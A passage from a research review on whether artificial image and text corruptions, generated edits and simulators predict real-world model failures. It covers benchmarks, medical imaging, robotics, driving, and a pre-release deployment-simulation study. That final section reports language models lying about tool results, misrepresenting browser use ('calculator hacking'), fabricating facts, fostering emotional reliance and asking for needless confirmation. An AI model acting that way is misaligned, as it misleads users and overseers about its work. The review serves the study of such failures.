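| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The evidence doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusions that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for natural ones overall and that nobody needs to photograph bad weather. They correlated raw scores without adjusting for ordinary accuracy, and their models range from a 2015 design to ones from 2023, so the better models may have done better on everything. They also used only one severity level.

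The low correlation for fog is more informative, because ordinary accuracy should have raised it too. Artificial frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the photo, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well, even though the two look different to a person. A tester therefore can't judge how well a corruption predicts real performance by how realistic it looks. Artificial brightness predicted performance at night poorly, which is less surprising because the standard brightness corruption makes photos lighter.

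*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also reports a very strong correlation, but it uses the same two datasets and so adds little independent support.

### Typed, spoken and translated questions

For language, *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest comparison of how much performance drops under artificial and natural changes. It tested four models that answer questions about a passage of text, using 1,190 questions. For the artificial typing test, a program gave each word a 25% chance of having one letter replaced by its neighbor on the keyboard. For the natural test, three people retyped the questions without seeing what they were typing, so they couldn't correct their mistakes.

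The team made similar pairs of tests for speech and translation. In the artificial speech test, a computer voice read each question aloud and speech-recognition software transcribed it. In the natural one, people read the questions instead. In the artificial translation test, a program translated the English questions into German and back, while the natural one started from German questions written by professional translators. The table gives the four models' average loss in F1, which measures how well the words of a model's answer match those of the correct one, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

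| How the question arrives | Loss from artificial errors | Loss from natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Speech | 5.3 | 13.9 |
| Translation from German | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The artificial typos greatly overstated the loss, partly because there were more of them. The program corrupted about 25% of the words and the typists about 9%. If the loss grows in proportion to the number of misspelled words, natural typos at the 25% rate would have caused a loss of about 6.7 points, and the difference in rate would explain about half of the gap. The loss may also depend on which words are misspelled. When the researchers corrupted every noun and adjective, the BERT model lost 11.7 points, compared with 6.7 when they corrupted every function word, such as "the" or "and". The loss measured with natural typos may be too low for real users, because the typists were copying correctly spelled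 questions.

For speech, by contrast, the artificial test underestimated the errors. Computer voices are clear and regular, so the software got about 17% of their words wrong, compared with 31% when people spoke. A company that tested its voice assistant only with computer voices would have expected less than half of the real drop in accuracy.

The four models ranked in the same order on artificial errors as on natural ones. BERT and a related model called RoBERTa were almost tied on clean questions, at 84.7 and 84.4, so a held-out score would not help someone choose between them. RoBERTa did better than BERT under all three kinds of artificial error and all three kinds of natural error. However, the other two models were well behind on clean questions, so the evidence for the agreement in ranking comes mostly from one pair of models.

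### Does training on artificial errors help with real ones?

Researchers often test whether training a model on artificial errors makes it better at handling natural ones. This is related to whether artificial tests predict natural failures, but the answers can differ. For example, robustness to brightness changes was one of Taori and colleagues' better predictors for ImageNetV2, but a model they trained on such changes did slightly worse on ImageNetV2 than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

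Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, found no useful benefit from such training. They scrambled letters, swapped neighboring letters or imitated keyboard slips in French, German and Czech sentences, then had models translate them into English. They also replaced words with real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and language learners' essays. The table gives results for one French model in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to a human translation.

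| Training data | Clean text | Keyboard slips | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Keyboard slips | 38.5 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Real misspellings | 28.8 | 6.6 | 36.0 |

Training a model on keyboard slips raised its score on keyboard slips by more than 30 points but slightly lowered its score on real misspellings. If the supplier of a deployed model trained it on the same perturbations that a tester uses, a high score may reflect little more than that training. A tester who can't see the training data should therefore include some less common perturbations.

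Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German misspellings to find out why the benefit didn't carry over. About a third spelled the word as it sounds, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and about another third left out a letter. Their artificial errors included neither type.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got a better result by adding the missing type of error, deleted letters. They left 60% of the training words unchanged and split the rest equally among words with deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped letters. On German text in which 39% of the words had real misspellings, the BLEU score rose from 12.5 to 23.3, while the score on clean text fell by less than a point. Without deletions in the training data, the score on misspelled text reached only 15.0. They also used a newer type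 of translation model, but the importance of deletions fits Belinkov and Bisk's analysis well.

Few people misspell 39% of their words. When only 2.4% of the German words had errors, the same training barely raised the score, from 32.7 to 33.0.

It is also debatable whether these misspellings were a natural shift. Real people made them, but the researchers inserted them into clean sentences written by somebody else, which is why Ravichander and colleagues class such errors as artificial. Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their training on unedited Reddit posts, where it made almost no difference. The score rose by half a point for French-to-English translation and fell by half a point for English-to-French. Reddit posts differ from standard text mainly in slang, new words, emoticons and grammar, which random typos don't imitate.

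### Repeat photographs of skin lesions

Medical photographs allow a direct comparison of artificial and natural changes, because clinics often photograph the same patch of skin several times. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The classifiers matched dermatologists on standard tests. They counted a classifier as inconsistent on a lesion if its estimated probability of melanoma was above the decision threshold in one image and below it in another.

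In one dataset, from a clinic that assesses patients remotely, repeat photographs produced inconsistent predictions for 24 of 79 lesions (30%). Computer alterations to a photo, such as rotating, flipping or brightening it, produced inconsistent predictions for 16 of 101 lesions (16%). On these figures, a clinic relying on the artificial test would have expected about half as much inconsistency as its own photographs produced.

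The comparison is only approximate. The 79 lesions were those with repeat photographs, while the 101 made up the whole test dataset, and lesions that staff photographed more than once may have been harder to assess. Both samples are also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 20% to 41% and 9% to 23%. Repeat photographs can differ from one another more than a photo differs from its rotated copy, because clinics may take them from different angles and distances, with or without a magnifying instrument. Across all of Young and colleagues' datasets, the artificial changes produced wrong predictions for between 6.5% and 22% of lesions.

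A doctor would find it more useful to know whether the artificial changes identify which lesions the classifier is unreliable on. If they did, the clinic could alter each photo by computer and ask for a second opinion whenever the prediction changed. The two percentages don't show this, because nearly all of the 16 lesions might be among the 24, or hardly any.

### Current vision and language models

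A blurred photo or a misspelled word may no longer be outside the training range of models that learn from huge collections of web images and text. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds that models combining vision and language are fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain so many examples. If so, a good result on such a corruption reveals little about how a model handles unfamiliar inputs. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) finds that recent models of this type are most sensitive to spatial changes and to resampling, which recalculates an image's pixels, for example when resizing it.

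Methods that help with natural shifts don't necessarily help with artificial ones either. *Uniformity First* (2025) examines methods that adjust a vision-language model to new data while it is in use. Existing methods helped with natural shifts, such as a change from photos to drawings, but tended to make the models worse on corrupted images.

For language models, several recent papers use more realistic errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) generates typos from each language's keyboard layout and finds that both large and small models lose accuracy. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collects more than 40,000 real typos from Wikipedia's edit history. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) tests models on both real misspellings and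 randomly inserted punctuation. But real misspellings that a program inserts into someone else's question are still artificial by Ravichander and colleagues' standard.

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, avoid this problem by using whole Wikipedia paragraphs from before and after a real edit. They keep a question only if its correct answer still appears in the edited paragraph. Across two standard question sets, the scores of 16 older models fell by less than 2%. The researchers then searched for edits that made those models fail and tried them on newer ones. The score of a November 2024 version of GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one of the resulting sets and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the other.

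Those losses don't show how often real edits cause failures, because the researchers selected edits that had already caused them. Some of the questions may also have been faulty. When people checked 210 of the older models' failures, they judged that in 14% of cases the correct answer could no longer be found. A similar share of faulty questions in the harder sets could explain much of GPT-4o's loss.

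The location of an edit mattered more than its type or size. When the older models failed, the edit had left the sentence containing the answer unchanged in only 34.5% of cases, compared with 71.5% when they still answered correctly. An artificial test that spreads typos evenly over a long passage will mostly miss that sentence, so it could make a model look more robust than it is.

Wu and colleagues also found that training on artificial errors helped older models handle real edits, sometimes more than training on real edits did. That agrees with Karpukhin and colleagues, but a benefit from training doesn't show that a model's score on artificial errors predicts its score on real ones. Wu and colleagues leave the relationship between the two kinds of robustness to future research.

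## Do realistic edits and simulations predict better?

Among models with similar ordinary accuracy, results on blurred photos or random typos are a poor guide to how each model handles naturally different data. One likely reason is that real changes are more specific. When a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, the contrast, sharpness and noise of its images change together, in much the same way for every patient. If a tester could reproduce that change in old X-rays with known diagnoses, the test might predict the real loss of accuracy much better. Several teams have tried to reproduce real changes using image generators, simulators and small physical cars, and have compared at least some of their predictions with real results.

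### Regenerating an X-ray as if another scanner had taken it

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, estimate what a patient's X-ray would have looked like if a different scanner had taken it. Their method has five steps:

1. Train an image generator on X-rays labelled with the scanner that took them and the patient's recorded sex. The generator needs no diagnoses.
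2. Give the generator one patient's X-ray and its labels. It computes a set of numbers, z, for everything the labels don't explain, such as the shape of this patient's ribs.
3. Change the scanner label and keep z the same.
4. Generate a new image from z and the new label.
5. Run the diagnostic model on the original images and the new ones, and compare its accuracy.

If x is the original image, s its scanner and s′ the new scanner, the new image x̂ is

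x̂ = g(z, s′), where z = h(x, s)

Here h is the part of the generator that analyses an image and g is the part that draws one. The new image shows the same patient, so the old diagnosis should still be correct if the generator preserves the signs of disease. Stammel and colleagues say only that it "largely" preserves anatomy, and they leave an evaluation by radiologists to future work.

To check the predictions, the team trained pneumonia detectors on chest X-rays from one make of scanner, Philips or IDC, and tested them on real X-rays from the other. They trained nine detectors for each direction, using three network designs with three random seeds each. They also trained detectors on one recorded sex and tested them on the other, then ran tests that changed both scanner and sex. In a separate experiment, the team trained nine models to rate breast density using images from one mammography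 scanner, then tested them on images from three others. For comparison, the team altered the original images in five simple ways: gamma correction (which lightens or darkens the mid-tones), contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur.

The table gives the correlation between the predicted and real changes in performance, and how often the regenerated images predicted the right direction.

| Real change | Results compared | Regenerated images | Best simple perturbation | Right direction |
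|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex | 36 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 27 | 0.69 | Lower | 96% |

Detectors moved to Philips images got worse, while those moved to IDC images improved. The regenerated images predicted both changes, but the simple perturbations did not predict the improvement. Performance here is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector ranks patients with pneumonia above the rest. For the move to Philips, the average error in the predicted change was 0.017, compared with 0.041 for the best simple perturbation. For the move to IDC, the error was 0.032, about the same as for blur.

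In mammography, the method usually predicted the direction of the change correctly but underestimated the loss, especially on the 2000D scanner. Its average error there was 0.031, compared with 0.033 to 0.040 for the simple perturbations. Since the simple perturbations predicted almost no loss, the regenerated images can have reproduced only a small part of the real drop.

### Two groups of nine detectors

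The 18 results behind the correlation of 0.93 come from two groups, nine detectors that moved to Philips and nine that moved to IDC. A method that predicts losses for one group and gains for the other will have a high correlation even if it can't distinguish between detectors within a group.

The paper also reports Kendall's τ, which helps to check this. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of results that the predictions put in the right order, minus the share they put in the wrong order. Eighteen results make 153 pairs, and 81 of those pair a Philips result with an IDC result. If all nine detectors lost accuracy on Philips and all nine gained on IDC, the method must have ordered those 81 pairs correctly, because it always predicted the right direction. Guessing on the other 72 pairs would then give a τ of about 81/153, or 0.53, compared with the reported 0.49.

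So the method predicted how a change of scanner would affect detectors of this kind, but apparently not which of the nine would perform best after the change. It would have been little help to a hospital choosing between detectors with equal held-out scores, which is the problem that underspecification creates. The results for the combined changes are slightly more encouraging, because τ was 0.83, and knowing only which of the four groups a detector belonged to would give at most about 0.77.

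Stammel and colleagues report no p-values because their results aren't independent, since the detectors share designs, training procedures and test images. They matched the real test images to the original ones by pneumonia rate and age for chest X-rays, and by breast density for mammograms. This isolates the effect of the scanner, but a new hospital would usually have a different mix of patients too.

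The comparison with simple perturbations favoured the generator, whose training data included images from the target scanners, though not from the test patients. The simple perturbations used no information about those scanners, and each had one fixed strength. In mammography, blurring therefore gave each model the same predicted loss for all three scanners, so it could not predict differences between them. A fairer comparison would adjust the brightness, contrast and sharpness of old images until they resembled unlabelled images from the new scanner. Varying the strength is practical, since Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, had already applied similar perturbations to chest X-rays and skin photos at six severity levels.

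A hospital can't run the test until some images from the new scanner exist, but it doesn't need diagnoses for them. That saves a lot of work when the disease is rare. Only 121 of the 6,179 Philips images in the main scanner test showed pneumonia, so a hospital would have to label several thousand X-rays to find a hundred cases.

Islam and colleagues also found a kind of failure that average precision can miss. When they altered images, the detectors usually ranked patients about as well as before, but the rates of true and false alarms at a fixed cut-off changed. Because average precision depends only on the ranking, a hospital that keeps its old cut-off could get many more false alarms from a new scanner even if average precision stayed the same.

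### Predicting a robot's failures from edited photos

Testing a robot is harder, because its success depends on a whole series of movements and a photo shows only one moment. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, describe a program called RoboART that predicts success from the first moment alone. It works with policies that control a robot arm from camera images:

1. The tester describes a change in words, such as a black trash can at the edge of the table. An image generator makes four edited versions of a photo of the scene, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.
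2. RoboART feeds the edited photo to the policy and reads out the policy's internal representation of it, which is a long list of numbers.
3. It measures how far this list is from those of the most similar training photos.
4. If the distance exceeds a cut-off, the photo counts as unfamiliar. RoboART sets the cut-off on ordinary photos, so that the share of unfamiliar ones equals the robot's ordinary failure rate.
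5. The predicted success rate for the change is the share of edited photos that don't count as unfamiliar.

For a robot that normally fails 35% of the time, 35% of ordinary photos will count as unfamiliar, though not necessarily the photos from failed attempts. The method assumes that failures and unfamiliar photos become more common together.

The team tested this with two policies for picking up objects, each of which succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. They made 12 real changes to the scene: three colors of light, three colors of table surface, four distracting objects, a person standing close by, and a different table height. Each policy made at least 20 attempts under each change, more than 500 in total.

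RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height would hurt one policy far more than having a person nearby. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimeters cut the policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference. Such predictions are useful because one might expect the opposite, since the training examples had objects in many positions on the table.

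Across the 12 changes, the predicted success rate was off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and real success were 0.8 and 0.7, respectively. Majumdar and colleagues describe the errors as roughly what one would expect from measuring success in about 20 attempts. If the true success rate is 50%, the rate measured in 20 attempts will miss it by about 9 points on average, so even perfect predictions would seem to be off by about that much. Their description is therefore fair for the first policy but too generous for the second, whose average error is twice as large.

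To find out whether the edits or the familiarity measure caused the errors, the team repeated the predictions with real photos of the changed scenes. The average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited photos. The comparison is noisy because there were only about 20 real photos for each change, versus 100 edited ones, but it gives no evidence that more realistic edits would have helped much.

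The edits still had visible faults. Changing the color of the light didn't change the shadows, and the program edited the overhead and wrist camera images separately, so a new object could have a different shape in each view. RoboART also can't predict the effect of anything a camera doesn't show, such as an object's weight. It needs the policy's internal representation, so an outside auditor who sees only the robot's movements can't use it.

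The predictions can also guide further training. The team collected about 100 new demonstrations under each of the three changes that RoboART rated worst for the first policy: blue light, a blue table surface and the different table height. After training on them, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often under those changes. It also did two to five times as well under other light and table colors that were not in the new demonstrations. A comparison with demonstrations from three randomly chosen changes would be needed to show how much of the improvement came from using RoboART to choose the changes.

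### Simulators that learn from video

Another approach is to let the policy act inside a video generator. Starting from one real image, the policy chooses a movement, the generator produces the next image, and the two steps repeat. The generator learns from recordings of real robots, so nobody has to build a virtual room by hand.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) used simulation to evaluate eight policies already on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. Each simulated trial started from the first images of a real one and ran for 30 seconds, and GPT-4o scored the robot's progress from 0 to 5. Over 4,186 simulated trials, the policies' scores correlated with the leaderboard at 0.989. Even with only eight policies, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.94 to 1.00. The whole evaluation took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

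Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained a smaller simulator for each task on about 600 recordings, which took one person about six hours to make. They then ran policies in the simulator and on a real robot from the same 20 starting positions per task. The simulated and real scores were strongly correlated on all four tasks, including mug grasping and rope routing, but the simulated scores were slightly too high on three of them. The policies included both half-trained and finished versions, which probably made them easier to rank. The starting positions also came from the simulator's training distribution.

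Both experiments are good evidence that a learned simulator can pick the better of two policies under familiar conditions. Predicting what a new condition will do is a different task. Suppose that policy i has a real success rate of s_ij under condition j, and that the simulator's error depends only on the condition:

m_ij = s_ij + b_j

Here m_ij is the simulated success rate and b_j is the error. When a tester compares two policies under the same condition, b_j cancels out and the ranking is correct. When the tester asks how much a policy loses between ordinary conditions (j = 0) and a new one, the simulator's answer is

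m_ij − m_i0 = (s_ij − s_i0) + (b_j − b_0)

and the errors cancel only if they are equal. Take two policies that succeed 70% and 50% of the time in normal light, and 40% and 20% in dim light. A simulator that ignored lighting would give 70% and 50% in both cases. It would rank the policies perfectly and miss a loss of 30 points.

Jeon and colleagues tested extreme environments by editing starting images to look like mines, spacecraft, disaster sites and five other places. They ran the same eight policies and found a correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena, whose leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms. They take this as a sign that the simulator could be used to evaluate policies before deployment in such places. But if mines really favored different policies, an accurate simulator would have agreed with the leaderboard less. A simulator in which the new background had no effect would have done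 very well on this test. Only real trials in a mine, or a reasonable imitation of one, could show whether the predictions are right.

A convincing picture isn't enough for any of these purposes. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 324,000 short simulated clips, most of them from a public competition, joined into longer runs. People scored each run from 0 to 3, mainly on whether it ended in the same success or failure as the real robot's attempt. Simulators with steadier backgrounds tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.45), because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background but is useless for testing a robot. Simulators that kept objects recognizable from frame to frame tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.88), though that figure is inflated because the human scores also gave some credit for visual quality. Small mistakes also accumulate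 over longer runs, because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next, so a simulator whose first few seconds look right may later lose track of the object the robot is holding.

### Small cars on real and simulated tracks

Driverless-car developers depend heavily on simulators, but matched tests in simulation and on a road are expensive and can be dangerous. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-meter indoor track, and a simulated copy of the car, track and room. They tested three neural networks that steer using camera images. As the car drove, they altered the images with 19 corruptions, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, each at five severities. They ran each of the 285 combinations of network, corruption and severity for one lap in simulation and one in reality.

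Each lap received a score from 0 for no failure to 15 for leaving the track for good in the first section. The scores matched in 58% of the combinations, were worse in reality in 27% and were worse in simulation in 15%. This understates the agreement, because two crashes in different parts of the track count as a mismatch. Simulation and reality agreed on whether the car stayed on the track throughout in about 85% of cases, though many of those were corruptions severe enough to cause failure in both.

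Disagreements between simulation and the real track matter more to a developer. Of 86 combinations that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the real track, an error that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call false confidence in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. About 18 failed only in simulation, which they call false alarms. They recommend reporting both, since false confidence leaves a dangerous fault in place and a false alarm wastes engineers' time.

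Stocco and colleagues also found a way to catch most of the hidden failures. They measured each network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and seeing how much its steering varied. Retesting only the 42 simulated passes with the highest uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 real failures, compared with about 12 for a random 42.

The real car used networks trained on real images, while the simulated car used networks trained on simulated ones, so some of the disagreement between their results may come from differences between the networks. On the real track, software added fog to the camera's images. The experiment therefore compares a real car with a simulated one under the same artificial changes, and provides no evidence about real fog.

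A newer comparison avoids the first problem. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems in each of four settings: on a real track, in a simulator, in a real car that received only simulated images, and in mixed reality, where a computer drew virtual objects into the real sensor data. One system was a neural network that steered by camera. The other used a depth sensor to detect obstacles and planned a route around them. Neither system failed on an easy course in any setting. The table shows the failures on a harder course, with an obstacle on a bend, and in a second room.

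| System and course | Real track | Simulator | Real car, simulated images | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

The simulator both raised false alarms and missed real failures. On the harder course, the false alarms may have been caused by the simulated images and not the obstacle, because the camera network had learned from real images and the simulator's were outside its training range. For the depth-sensor system, the team traced the missed failures to perception. When they gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the system completed all eight runs in both reality and simulation. The simulated sensor's data had been too clean to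 cause the mistakes that the real sensor's data did.

Fisher's exact test suits samples this small, and by that test only the difference between 0 of 5 and 5 of 5 is clearly more than chance (p ≈ 0.008). For 4 of 8 against 0 of 8, p is about 0.08, and for 3 of 3 against 0 of 3 it is 0.1. Mixed reality matched the real track in every row, which is encouraging, but in the second room a match was almost certain. The mixed-reality car drove in that room and saw it through its own camera, so if the room caused the failures, the test included the cause. A developer who can already drive in the new place also has less need of a prediction.

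### What the better predictions have in common

The methods that predicted real changes best started from a specific change. Stammel and colleagues named the scanner, and Majumdar and colleagues described the trash can or the blue light. A general robustness test can't distinguish between moves to different scanners, and in the chest X-ray experiment one move did harm while the other helped.

They also made that change in real images and left most of the image unchanged. Regenerated X-rays keep the patient's anatomy, RoboART keeps the robot's actual workspace, and mixed reality keeps the camera's own noise. The simulator that replaced everything introduced other differences that the camera network could not handle. How real an edit looks to a person is a weaker guide to how well it predicts, as the artificial frost and fog in the street-scene experiment showed. RoboART also did well despite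 its faulty shadows. An edit has to reproduce whatever affects the model, and a tester usually can't see what that is.

For this reason the edits need checking against real outcomes, which happens less often than one might hope. Of the 235 papers on driving simulation that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 179 tried to make simulated and real tests agree more closely. Only 61 measured the results in more than one of four ways, such as how realistic the sensor data were and how the car behaved. The review points out that a more realistic image may leave the car's behavior unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car is close to its braking limit. It also argues that the evidence needed depends on how the simulator is used, because finding faults, comparing two versions, passing or failing a car and estimating its risk on the road place different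 demands on it. Independent checks are also difficult because 188 of the papers released no code, data or other materials. In the work on X-rays and robot arms, researchers tested prediction methods they had built themselves.

A successful check on one change doesn't show that the method will work for another. In mammography, the same generator and the same nine models gave an average error of 0.003 for the Clearview scanner and 0.031 for the 2000D. A hospital that had checked the method only on the Clearview would have greatly underestimated its error on the 2000D.

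The bank could roughly estimate this risk from its own history. Suppose it opened a branch in another town five years ago and now knows which of that branch's borrowers repaid. It could take the loan model and records it had before the opening, edit the old applications to resemble the ones it expected from that town, and compare the accuracy this predicts with the model's actual accuracy on the branch's borrowers. The edits should change incomes, debts and years in the job as well as employment type. If the prediction was wrong by ten points for that branch, the bank shouldn't expect to do much better for the next one. Repeating this for several past openings would show how much the error varies, as long as nobody adjusts the edits after seeing the actual results.

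## How well do tests before release forecast failures in live use?

X-rays from a second scanner and trials with a real robot arm are closer to live use than blurred photos are, but the researchers still chose the cases, ran the model themselves and knew the right answers. In live use, customers find new things to ask for, suppliers change their data formats, and engineers update the surrounding software. The most direct evidence of how well tests predict failures comes from forecasting the failures before a release and counting them afterwards.

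Few published studies compare test forecasts with failures in live use, partly because correct answers often arrive late or never, as in lending. The records are also private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) points out that AI companies usually can't share their users' conversations with outside researchers. And when a test reveals a serious fault, the developer will probably fix it before release, so nobody learns how often it would have occurred.

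### Replaying real conversations through a new model

OpenAI has made such a comparison for its own language models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, called deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, discarding the old model's reply and everything after it.
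3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Have a language model check the replies for 20 undesired behaviors, such as hateful content or lying about what a tool returned.
5. Use the share of replies that show each behavior as the forecast of its rate after release.
6. After the release, check a sample of the new model's live replies in the same way, and compare.

This method keeps the input fixed and changes the model, which is the reverse of a perturbation test. The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026, leaving out business customers and conversations with attached files. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcomes, but made those for the earlier models in hindsight.

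For nine kinds of disallowed content, the team compared the simulation with real prompts that OpenAI had kept because they had made earlier models misbehave. The team checked whether each method correctly predicted if the content would become more or less common than under the previous model. In the 13 comparisons where the live rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the selected prompts 7 times. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the selected prompts 9 times.

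The simulation was right 12 times and the selected prompts 7 times. Three of the five comparisons behind that gap concern extremism. No model failed on the selected extremism prompts, so they predicted no change. The team reasonably counted this as wrong, since prompts that every model handles perfectly can't forecast a change, but it means much of the gap comes from one uninformative set of prompts. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the selected prompts 7 times.

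A developer also can't know before a release which rates will change 1.5-fold. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's live rates by at least 1.5-fold for eight of the 20 behaviors, and the live rate then moved in the predicted direction for five of those eight. The team's method suffers less from this problem because it compares two simulated rates, which cancels out any constant bias in the simulation.

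The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
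| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

### No better overall than assuming no change

The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast p by how surprising it made the live result:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here N is the number of live replies checked and K is the number that showed the behavior. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p ≈ 0.66), so the hypothesis failed. The average depends heavily on a few common behaviors. The simulation scored much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts. These differences roughly cancelled out, and its error on calculator hacking made its average worse.

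Some of the more favorable figures are weaker than they look. Across 60 pairs of behavior and release, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the live rates on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easy to achieve because some behaviors are always about a hundred times as common as others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives 0.87. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of 1.5-fold for the method. Assuming no change gives about the same median error for GPT-5.4.

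The simulation did better where rates changed. For 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, it was closer to the live rate than a forecast of no change. This comparison favors the simulation, however, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold for all 11.

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning the team filed them publicly in advance. According to the paper's appendix, the team filed forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and filed new ones on April 20. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts also didn't beat the assumption that rates would stay unchanged (p ≈ 0.64).

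### Unfaithful test environments and changed inputs

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three. Still, the method is good at revealing that this behavior exists. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later found it with an automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies.

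A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the live one, or because users have started sending different messages. To separate the two causes, the team ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation again, this time on conversations from its own live use. If A is the rate in that run, then

forecast / live rate = (A / live rate) × (forecast / A)

The first ratio compares the same model on the same kind of conversation inside and outside the simulation, so it measures how much the simulation distorts the results. The second compares old and new conversations in the same environment, so it measures the effect of changed inputs. The two errors can cancel, so if the simulation halves a rate and using old conversations doubles it, the forecast is correct by chance.

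For GPT-5.4, changed inputs alone never caused more than about a 2.5-fold error, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the rate of calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that ran the model differently from ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this. Only a forecast for a later model can show whether the correction worked.

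Changes in the inputs mattered little here, partly because the models were released within months of one another and did similar jobs. A new tool or a much more capable model could change what people ask for, and the team warns against assuming that the method would still work then. For a typical behavior, the live rate also varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one release to the next, although OpenAI also updated the model's standing instructions during that time.

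Faithful simulation is hardest for agents, because the files and online services they used may have changed since, and an unreleased agent can't safely act on live systems. For coding agents, researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses, then asked a judge model to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. At first, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, where 50% is chance, once the imitating model had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to online services. GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior in these simulations were also close to its rates in live use, which is better evidence that the simulations are faithful than the judge's near-chance accuracy.

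Rare failures remain out of reach. OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### What carries over to perturbation tests

The selected prompts, which forecast failures less accurately than the simulation did, were messages from real users that OpenAI chose because they had caused failures. OpenAI used them unedited, whereas perturbation tests alter inputs systematically, so the prompts' poor forecasts aren't evidence against those tests. This result is more relevant to collections of failures found by search, which also overrepresent difficult inputs.

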